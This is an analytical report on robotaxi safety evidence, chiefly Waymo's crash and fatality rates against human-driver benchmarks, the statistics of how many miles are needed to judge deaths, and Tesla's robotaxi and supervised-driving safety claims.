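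Jang also found that two other types made up an unusually small share of driverless crashes. The share that involved turning across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share in human crashes, depending on the definitions, and the share that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. A small share could result from an excess of other crashes rather than a low rate, but combined with Waymo's rates, these results agree with the fall in intersection crashes. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because the model's known errors put too many crashes in that category. Federal records lack the detail to check the turning category directly.

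### Who was responsible

Waymo's headline figures include crashes regardless of fault, which Waymo calls a legal question. Third-party liability claims are a closer measure of fault, because they are made against one party's insurer for harm to another. Swiss Re and Waymo researchers wrote two studies of such claims together. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims and 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers in the same postal areas. The second, the 25.3-million-mile study that found 92% fewer injury claims, also found 88% fewer property-damage claims.

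These percentages are based on few claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports nine property-damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have had about 75 and 25, respectively. With only two injury claims, the data are consistent with a true reduction of about 71% to 99%. Waymo (2024) called the study robust evidence that it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. That is a reasonable reading of the property-damage result. The injury result agrees with it but would be weak evidence on its own.

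Judgements of fault based on written crash reports are less reliable. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 driverless crashes they kept, but the companies write the descriptions. Jang's study shows how much that can matter. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, working from the companies' text, reached the same conclusion in only 7, even though it was instructed to ignore fault and consider only contact. Jang therefore used the contact records for the rear-end ratio. The three researchers in Teoh's study may be less easily swayed by a company's wording than a language model, but they read the same kind of text.

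### The insurers' own count

Most of the evidence on crash rates comes from Waymo or its partners, so the IIHS study matters more than its modest size suggests. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger each coded the written crash reports. They used the answer that at least two of them gave and discussed the cases where all three differed. They counted 64 police-reportable crashes by Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75% for the reduction.

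| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure is not yet a reason to worry, because it rests on only two crashes in just over half a million miles. That is consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

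The comparisons by crash type also rest on small numbers. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle in two of the two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91% below the human rate. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Waymo later counted 9 cyclist injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 65, which suggests that the earlier excess was due to chance.

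IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers. That figure excludes seven of the 64 Waymo crashes because their injury severity was unknown. Counting all seven as injury crashes, but none of the human-driver crashes of unknown severity, would still leave a reduction of 72%.

The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo, because its fleet mileage came from Kusano's 2025 paper and its crash descriptions came from company filings. Nearly all the descriptions had redactions. The study also concluded that reading the descriptions by hand cannot continue as fleets grow. About two thirds of the incidents in Jang's collection happened after 2024, the last year the IIHS study covers.

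### Why San Francisco gives both 35% and 90%

In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction, while Waymo reports 90%. The two figures measure different outcomes and compare Waymo with different groups of human drivers.

| Comparison in San Francisco | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
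| IIHS, injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76% |
| Waymo, injury crashes, without the correction for unreported ones | 0.67 | 4.56 | 85% |
| Waymo, injury crashes, as published | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Most of the gap disappears once both figures count injuries. Only 5 of the 25 San Francisco crashes in the IIHS sample involved a known injury, so the 76% is imprecise. But Waymo clearly had many minor crashes there.

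The police may also have missed many minor human crashes. Injuries occurred in 53% of the human crashes on record in the San Francisco area, compared with 29% in Phoenix. It seems more likely that fewer minor crashes reach the police in San Francisco than that its drivers have more dangerous crashes. California's reporting threshold was $1,000 of damage in these years, while Arizona's was $300. If minor crashes are missing from the records, the human rate of 2.40 is too low and the 35% understates Waymo's advantage.

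A 28% jump in the federal mileage estimate for San Francisco in 2024 has a similar effect. IIHS thinks the jump may reflect an error or a change in state reporting. If human mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, the reduction would have been about 41%. IIHS tested the effect of such problems and found they made no real difference to its overall result.

Much of the remaining difference between the two benchmarks comes from the area they cover. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urbanized area, including Oakland and other nearby places, although Waymo's cars then drove roughly within San Francisco County. Human drivers in the quieter parts of the region lowered the IIHS average. Waymo uses county data and weights it by location, so its benchmark better matches where its cars drive. Even without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's human injury rate is about 3.6 times the IIHS figure.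 Area and weighting can't explain the whole gap, because the years and some definitions also differ, but they raise Waymo's benchmark considerably relative to the IIHS figure.

Waymo's local benchmark is better for judging whether a Waymo is safer than a human driver on the same San Francisco streets. The IIHS figure of 35% suggests that Waymo's advantage may be much smaller for minor crashes than for injuries, but with 25 crashes, the data are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from 4% to 58%.

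### The effect of empty cars

In Jang's data, 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car, close to the share that IIHS found for Waymo alone. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. The share of driverless crashes with an injury was 44% when the car had people in it and 14% when it was empty. Jang calculated that comparing only the occupied driverless cars with human-driven ones narrows the gap to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap. The adjustment is imperfect, because a car carrying a passenger may take different routes, at different times and speeds, from one returning to its depot.

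That 42% applies to how often a crash injures someone, not to Waymo's advantage in injury crashes per mile, much of which comes from crashing less often. If every driverless car in Jang's sample had carried people, and their crashes had caused injuries as often as those of the occupied cars, injury crashes would have been 1.56 times as common. As a rough calculation, multiplying Waymo's injury rate by 1.56 reduces its advantage over the benchmark from 82% to about 72%. The IIHS sample suggests a smaller multiplier, 1.39, and an advantage of 75%.

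Also removing the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes and its location weighting would reduce the advantage to about 47%. That figure is too low, because both adjustments correct for real differences. Waymo still has an advantage when every disputed choice goes against it, but the exact figure of 82% depends on several of those choices.

Whether to remove the effect of empty cars depends on the question. For everyone on a city's streets, each driverless mile has a real benefit because it puts fewer people at risk. Passengers don't get this benefit, since the car is never empty when they are inside. Empty trips also add to the miles used to calculate the crash rate. If half of all Waymo's miles carried no passenger, which is close to what Hubbard found for California, dividing all its injury crashes by only the miles with a passenger would double the published rate. That would still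 be about 64% below the benchmark for human drivers.

IIHS warns that extra traffic could cancel the benefit of empty cars. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. Waymo could have claimed a higher threshold, because at 18% of the human injury rate, its cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. This calculation applies only to miles that replace human driving. A robotaxi trip that replaces a walk or a train journey adds some risk of a crash, however good the software is.

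### Where the record runs out

Waymo publishes comparisons for only five of the fifteen metropolitan areas where it now operates, and only for surface streets. It says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. None of the five areas gets much snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that these vehicles are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

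Waymo points out that its benchmark uses human drivers in the same counties, who also had no snow. This answers the objection that the comparison is unfair, but the comparison doesn't help predict how the cars will perform in a Denver winter.

Jang's insurance paper raises the same problem for an insurer that has to set a price in a new city. It estimates that Waymo drove about 116 million miles in the period studied, more than 90% of them in three metropolitan areas. The paper's model blends each city's own crash record with experience from elsewhere, giving the local record a weight between 0, which ignores it, and 1, which relies on it alone. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even cities where Waymo already operated had too little data for an insurer to rely on their records alone, and a new city would have no local record to use.

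New software poses a similar difficulty, because Jang treats each release as an abrupt change in risk, whereas a population of human drivers changes slowly. Waymo combines the data from all its releases, arguing that smaller groups would have too few crashes to compare and that it checks each new version before putting it on the road. Smaller groups would indeed have too few crashes, but this also means that nobody could quickly detect a bad release from the published average. Waymo's assurance about its newest software therefore depends mostly on its internal testing.

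Trends in Waymo's crash numbers are also hard to interpret. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Much of that fall may be due to a change in reporting rules, because companies no longer had to report many trivial contacts after June 2025. The IIHS data, which exclude trivial contacts throughout, show a smaller fall, from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Raw counts, by contrast, can make Waymo's record appear to be getting worse. Its reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but its driverless mileage there grew faster, from 5 million in 2024 to an average of about 41 million a year over the following eighteen months.

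Some sceptics told the newspaper that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify incidents. Another robotaxi company, Cruise, failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to a consent order with federal regulators in 2024. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, that its sensors detect contacts a human might miss, and that NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies.

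It is hard to imagine that Waymo hid enough crashes to account for the whole gap between its injury rate and the benchmark. It would have had to hide about 841 injury crashes, many involving other drivers, pedestrians or police officers who could report them. The mileage is harder for outsiders to check, but Waymo's injury rate would match the benchmark only if its cars had driven fewer than 50 million miles instead of 271 million.

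Misclassification of borderline cases is more plausible, particularly in deciding whether someone was hurt. Waymo has made at least one change in this area that can raise its own injury count. According to its March 2025 release notes, it had begun to count injuries of unknown severity when the written report mentioned them (Waymo, 2025).

Kusano told the Los Angeles Times that the data are "quite conclusive" that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers in the cities where they operate. The evidence supports this claim for injury crashes on surface streets. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco agreed that the best automated cars crash less often than people, but said nobody can yet say the same of the whole industry. IIHS wants every company to report its mileage each month, by location and by whether a person was supervising.

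## How many miles does it take to judge deaths, and what has the fleet cost?

Waymo's comparisons with human drivers stop at serious injuries because deaths are rare. On the streets its cars use, human drivers are in more than a hundred injury crashes for every fatal one. A fleet therefore has to drive much further before a low number of deaths is evidence of safety than before a low number of injuries is.

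### Where 275 million miles comes from

The simplest case is a fleet with no deaths at all. If deaths occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the Poisson formula gives the probability of none in *m* miles as e^(−*rm*). For a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of a clean record shrinks with every mile. Once that chance has fallen to 5%, a clean record shows with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is below the human one. The distance required is

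e^(−*rm*) = 0.05, so *m* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

At the 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 272 million miles.

The better-known figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It is based on the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's whole fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

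Each death adds to the requirement. The table extends the same calculation to fleets with one, two or three deaths.

| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.10 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Even these distances show only that a fleet is better than human drivers by some unknown amount. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To show that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock used the formula

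*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the fleet's. The number 1.645 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The answer is 11 billion miles. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are extremely hard to prove. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

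These formulas leave out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses a Bayesian method that starts from a stated degree of confidence that the design meets its safety goal. It then calculates how many extra death-free miles a fleet needs after one death to support the same claim as before. In the table above, that figure is 159 million. In the Bayesian model, the total mileage needed grows without limit as the claimed death rate approaches the engineering goal, but the extra mileage after a death does not. This result is more forgiving, but it depends on whether the initial confidence was justified.

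Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo's growth does not contradict this, because the company collected most of its miles by running a taxi service. The evidence about deaths is therefore arriving after the public has taken the risk.

### The fatal crashes

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in its five main areas, almost exactly the distance needed to judge its death rate if there had been no fatal collisions. But Westword, a Denver newspaper, counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by August 2026, and the Los Angeles Times later described the same three.

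The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a driver hit an empty Waymo from behind while it was stopped in traffic. The collision involved at least five other vehicles and killed one person and a pet. According to the Los Angeles Times, no car without a safety driver had been in a fatal crash before. Later in 2025, in Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider into the road.

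The third crash was in Dallas on the night of August 7, 2026. Police told Fox 4 that a vehicle hit a man crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way (*Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*). Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, gives more detail, much of it from the company. The Waymo, again empty, was doing about 24 mph when it detected the man some 150 feet ahead, and it began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. An SUV travelling at about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone then threw him roughly 30 feet, and he struck the left rear side of the Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph. Police said nobody was at fault.

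None of these accounts blames the Waymo, and none of the people who died was a Waymo passenger. Waymo still can't claim zero deaths under the 272-million-mile test, because the human rate in that test includes people who died in crashes that the surviving drivers did nothing to cause. A count of only the crashes that Waymo caused would need a human rate restricted in the same way, with the same standard of fault.

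The first two crashes also appear to be among the three in Waymo's serious-injury figures. Two of those three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix, the only part of Arizona covered. If the police reports for both fatal crashes were available in time, only one of the three caused serious injury but no death. The Dallas crash is not included because it happened after June and outside the five areas covered.

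### The wrong way to compare

Waymo's three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles don't show that its cars are as deadly as human drivers. The rate works out to 1.11 per 100 million miles, almost identical to the national rate of 1.10 deaths, but the calculation includes the Dallas crash and leaves out the miles driven after June or in Dallas. It also compares city streets with a national average that includes motorways.

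The most serious mistake is to compare the national rate, which counts people killed, directly with the Waymo figure, which counts vehicles in fatal crashes. In the San Francisco collision, one death would add six or more vehicles to the second kind of count.

The comparable measure for human drivers is the fatal crash involvement rate, which is the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile driven. In 2021, the rate for passenger vehicles on surface streets was about 25 per billion miles in Phoenix's county, 33 in San Francisco and 22 in Los Angeles. At these rates, and at the national rate of about 22 for Austin and Atlanta, human drivers would have had roughly seven fatal crashes over the miles Waymo drove in each place, compared with Waymo's two.

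Two deaths instead of an estimated seven is a reduction of about 70%, but with a count of only two, the 95% interval runs from a 97% reduction to no reduction. The estimate of seven is also rough. American road death rates have fallen by about a fifth since 2021, which would lower the estimate to nearly six, and San Francisco's rate is probably too high for the quieter suburbs that Waymo now serves.

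The hours when Waymo's cars drive push the estimate the other way. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* reports that the fatal crash rate on weekend nights is 6.2 times that on weekday daytimes. The share of Waymo's driving done overnight is four times the share for human drivers, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). The company's regular comparisons still don't adjust for time of day, but this newer research combines crash records with hourly traffic data. Across 127 million miles, it found 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the same places and times, and 53% of that difference came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. *Do time of day and day of week matter* reports that Waymo's serious or fatal crashes were also significantly rarer than human drivers' between midnight and 4 a.m.

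Location matters at least as much. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston, and Waymo calculates that a national average is wrong by a factor of about three in each city. The required distance is 3 divided by the human death rate, so a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 800 million miles on streets with a third of the national rate, but only about 90 million on streets with three times that rate. The 275 million mile figure is therefore a poor threshold for any particular city.

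### What the other evidence suggests about deaths

The small numbers available do not support applying the 95% reduction in serious crashes to deaths. Human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes, of which about seven would have been fatal. Waymo had three, of which apparently two were fatal. This higher share of fatal crashes could easily be chance, or Waymo's cars could be preventing most serious crashes except those in which somebody else hits them very hard.

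Scanlon and colleagues warn that performance in minor crashes may not predict performance in fatal ones, because the mix of crash types differs. On freeways, front-to-rear collisions make up 45% to 53% of police-recorded crashes but only 9% to 23% of fatal ones.

On surface streets, this difference probably favours Waymo. The most prominent fatal crashes there involve pedestrians, vehicles meeting at intersections, and single vehicles, and Waymo has cut injury crashes of each type by more than 90%. Freeways are less promising because the prominent types there include not only single-vehicle crashes but also front-to-rear and secondary crashes, the two types Waymo has reduced least.

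Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more informative, because a system that obeys speed limits and can't drive drunk would avoid many of the crashes in the first group almost by definition. But crashes between human drivers don't include fatal mistakes that only software would make, and Waymo ran the test itself.

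Judging by all the evidence, Waymo's cars are probably involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers on the same streets, but the death record alone is not enough to prove it. A fleet much more dangerous than human drivers would almost certainly have had more than two fatal crashes by now.

Waymo may soon have driven enough miles for a firmer answer. For freeways, Scanlon and colleagues calculated that a fleet with 75% fewer fatal crashes would need 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. By the same method, Waymo would need about 380 million miles on surface streets, where fatal crashes are more common. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, it would reach that distance in early 2027. A 50% reduction would require about a billion miles to detect, and a 25% reduction more than 4 billion.

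Waymo says it will report on deaths once such calculations indicate that a significant result is possible. It has already published its fatal-crash benchmarks, which makes it harder to choose a flattering one later. But a company that can see its own count could still time its report, publishing just before a bad month or waiting until just after a good one. Announcing a date or mileage in advance would prevent this. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, recommends that companies justify the period they report on.

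### Paying for the miles

Waymo passed one million rider-only miles in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). It drove more than half of its current total after September 2025.

| End of month | Total rider-only miles (millions) | Added since previous row (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127 | |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 44 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 | 50 |
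| June 2026 | 271.3 | 50.7 |

The fleet now drives more than twice as far in a quarter as Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical 100 cars would drive in a year. Quarterly mileage hardly grew in spring 2026, but the figure excludes the newer cities, where much of the expansion has taken place. A recall in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, which is a good indication of the fleet's size.

This growth has needed a lot of outside money. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026, when investors valued it at $126 billion. Alphabet reports Waymo's profit or loss only as part of a group called Other Bets, which lost $4.4 billion in 2024 and about $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 loss included a charge of about $2.1 billion for pay at Waymo.

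The cars probably account for only a small part of the cost. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2021 that a fully equipped car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class. At an assumed $150,000 each, all 4,488 vehicles would have cost about $670 million, less than a tenth of what Other Bets lost in 2025. A company also has to pay for software engineers, computing, depots and support staff, and it needs most of them before its first driverless mile.

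General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise from 2016, but Cruise's driverless fleet never came close to the mileage needed to judge deaths. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, a little over a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Amazon reportedly paid at least $1.2 billion for Zoox in 2020. Neither Amazon nor Tesla lists its robotaxi spending separately in its accounts, so outsiders cannot compare how much each company has spent per mile.

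### Old miles and new cars

Investors who value Waymo at $126 billion expect it to grow, and a larger fleet would produce evidence faster. If Waymo reaches its reported goal of 20,000 cars and each drives as much as now, the fleet will cover a billion miles in a little over a year. But growth also means driving on freeways, in snow and in unfamiliar cities, where the existing record is a poor guide. If the cars are worse in those conditions, a larger fleet will do more harm before anyone can measure it.

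The software changes too, and Waymo's published averages combine all its releases. Human drivers would be in only one or two fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drives in the five areas in three months. A new version as dangerous as a human driver would have about a one-in-four chance of getting through its first three months without any. Waymo could therefore replace a version long before it had driven enough miles to judge its rate of fatal crashes.

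Serious-injury crashes would reveal a problem much sooner, since human drivers would have about 11 of them in the same quarter. In March 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported 92% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over 170 million miles, which implies about three crashes. The June edition, covering 220 million miles, and the latest figures, covering 271 million, also imply about three. Unless later police reports add to the count, Waymo's cars had no new serious crashes in those areas in the first half of 2026, over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 21.

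That result describes the current fleet far better than the lifetime average does, but the fleet is changing again as Waymo begins to introduce the Ojai, a new vehicle that the Los Angeles Times describes as better equipped for snowy roads. Waymo's existing record comes largely from the Jaguar I-Pace.

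## What is known about other robotaxi fleets and driver-assistance systems?

American companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, so most of Waymo's competitors have a public list of crashes but no public mileage. Without the mileage, nobody can calculate their crash rates or tell whether their safety records match Waymo's.

IIHS found 159 police-reportable crashes in the federal data for 2021 to 2024. Of these, 89 involved Waymo's vehicles, 50 Cruise's, 10 Zoox's and 10 other companies'. Comparing the fleets' safety also requires the miles each one drove, because ten crashes would be an excellent record over 20 million miles but a poor one over 1 million.

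NHTSA analysts sorted 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 by type. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, reported that the automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the system on. A stationary car is usually the one that gets hit, though it may have stopped somewhere it shouldn't have. Espeland (2026) presented the same data in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* and added that NHTSA was making no safety claims.

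### Tesla's zero

In October 2026 Tesla published a safety report for its robotaxis that includes a human benchmark. It covers 3.11 million driverless miles between January 22, when Tesla began to remove its safety monitors, and October 18. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), about two thirds of those miles were in Austin and most of the rest in Dallas and Houston. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists.

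Under the Poisson formula, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance (e^(−9.1)) of having no injury crashes over the same distance.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers (Tesla's estimate) | Tesla's count | Chance of zero at the human rate | Smallest reduction that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 9.1 | 0 | 0.01% | 59% |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 0 | 1.7% | 10% |
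| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 0 | 59% | None |

The last column uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A fleet that averages 3.7 injury crashes over this distance would have none 2.5% of the time, and 3.7 is 41% of the 9.1 expected of human drivers. On Tesla's own figures, its cars therefore have at least 59% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The airbag result is much weaker evidence. The pedestrian result is no evidence that the cars are safer, because a fleet of ordinary drivers would more likely than not have hit no pedestrians either.

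Most of this evidence is very new. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI gave investors those figures in July. Live in the Future (2026) calculated that a human driver would have had about a 35% chance of the same result. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that the fleet reached that total in early September. The fleet therefore drove about two thirds of the miles in the October report during the last six or seven weeks the report covers.

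On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether these include supervised miles. They may well include them, because Tesla's driverless counter stood at 3.64 million on October 25 and had been rising by about 75,000 miles a day. The fleet would have had to average about 167,000 driverless miles a day from then on to reach 10 million without supervised miles.

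### What Tesla leaves out

Tesla's injury count covers only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla Mag describes one crash that this rule excludes, in which another vehicle hit an SUV and knocked it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. Someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo would count that crash. Tesla's rule would exclude many of Waymo's injury crashes, because other drivers often rear-end Waymo's cars.

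Excluding the crash would be fair if the human benchmark also excluded crashes of that kind, but that seems unlikely. Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's Austin benchmark of 3.25, which includes every injury crash regardless of who struck whom. With the excluded crash put back, Tesla's fleet had one injury crash against the 9.1 expected of human drivers, a reduction of 89%, with an interval from 39% to nearly 100%. Waymo's cars in Austin would have had between one and two injury crashes over the same distance, so these figures can't show which fleet is safer.

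Outsiders can check only part of Tesla's claimed safety advantage. In the critical newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counted 24 driverless Tesla crashes in federal reports up to September, one of which put someone in hospital. By then the fleet had driven nearly 2 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have about six injury crashes, according to Tesla's benchmark. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 2% chance of one or no injury crashes. The count therefore supports Tesla's advantage, but only narrowly.

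A bigger uncertainty is whether the benchmark fits the streets where Tesla's driverless cars operate. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that Tesla keeps these cars off highways and inside mapped, low-speed areas. In the 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla has reported, with and without monitors, the median speed beforehand was 1 mph, and UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026) gives the highest as 29 mph. The low median is weak evidence that the streets are slow, since most automated cars of any make are stationary when they crash. If human drivers on these streets have only half as many injury crashes as Tesla estimates, one crash in 3.11 million miles is no longer statistically significant evidence of an improvement.

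Tesla also leaves out the miles its robotaxis drove with a safety monitor aboard. Motorhead counted 19 crashes in that period, two of them with injuries. Tesla has not published the mileage, but Fortune (2026) estimated it at 800,000 miles by early 2026. About two injury crashes would be expected over that distance at Tesla's benchmark rate, so by this rough estimate the monitored cars did no better than human drivers. The monitored and driverless cars together had 3 injury crashes, compared with about 11 expected at the benchmark rate. That is a reduction of 74%, with an interval from 23% to 95%.

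Neither of the two injuries seems to have been caused by software alone. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* (2026) describes both crashes, which happened in July 2025. In one, an SUV ran into the back of a Tesla that was moving forward at 2 mph, and the monitor later reported pain. In the other, the car had stopped and did not start moving again, so a remote operator took over, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.

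Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January 22. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describe no such crashes. Tesla includes the five crashes in its published count, but they make its record harder to interpret because a person was doing some of the driving.

Until 2026, Tesla redacted every description of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, which Electrek notes no other robotaxi operator had done. Many of the first 17 descriptions Tesla released involved other drivers hitting a stationary Tesla. In others, the car clipped objects at low speed while the software was driving, including a hanging chain, a trailer hitch and a wooden pole.

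Tesla still redacts the crash descriptions for its test fleet, so only Tesla and NHTSA can read them. In September 2026, four Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels crashed while test drivers were at the controls and the driver-assistance system was on. AutoGuide lists two minor injuries, one requiring hospital treatment, and a collision at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla filed all four as Level 2 crashes, so they fall outside its robotaxi report. They are the closest thing to public evidence of how the Cybercab behaves at high speed.

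Crash counts also omit dangerous driving that doesn't lead to a crash. NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools, though none of those incidents involved a collision, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026).

### Zoox, Apollo Go and driverless trucks

Much less is known about the other fleets. Zoox's 10 police-reportable crashes all happened before it opened its Las Vegas service to the public, and it has not published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Baidu's Apollo Go may have carried more passengers than any American company except Waymo, but the U.S. federal reporting order does not cover its service in China. Its total of 20 million rides is not enough to calculate a crash rate, which requires the number of crashes and miles driven.

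Of the 1,493 crashes in NHTSA's analysis, 37 involved heavy vehicles. Even if the trucks' mileage were known, they would need a separate human benchmark, because loaded trucks on motorways have different kinds of crashes from taxis in town, and human truck drivers are professionals.

### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

Tesla makes much larger claims for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software it sells to car owners, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. Motorhead cites Tesla's claim of nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles for its older Autopilot system in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune.

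Part of the gap comes from how crashes are defined. Tesla uses data that its cars send automatically and treats an airbag deployment as the sign of a severe collision, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. For the "U.S. average", it uses a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. If two cars collide, no airbag deploys and one car is towed, the U.S. total rises by two vehicles, but Tesla's count of severe collisions would not change even if one of the cars were a Tesla.

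Some of the errors make Tesla look worse than it should. Police never hear about some crashes. The mileage in Tesla's calculation includes lorries and motorcycles, but the sample leaves out crashes in which no passenger vehicle was towed. Tesla accepts that its assumptions could make the average too high or too low.

Road type is a harder problem. Crashes per mile are rarer on highways, so a system that people use mostly there will look safe even if it changes nothing. Tesla deals with this by publishing separate results for highways and other roads, but the federal sources have no matching split. It therefore borrows one from Teslas that people drive manually:

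US highway rate = US overall rate × (manual Tesla highway rate / manual Tesla overall rate)

Dividing the supervised highway rate by this estimate gives

(supervised highway rate / manual Tesla highway rate) × (manual Tesla overall rate / US overall rate)

The second bracket has nothing to do with the software. If manually driven Teslas have half as many major collisions as the average American vehicle, whether because they are newer, have different owners, or because of the mismatch between airbags and towing, then software with no effect will appear to halve crashes. Tesla defends the borrowed split by pointing to its three million American cars, which cover every state and more than 30 billion miles a year. A sample that large makes the figure precise, but it still includes only Tesla owners, who may not be representative of American drivers.

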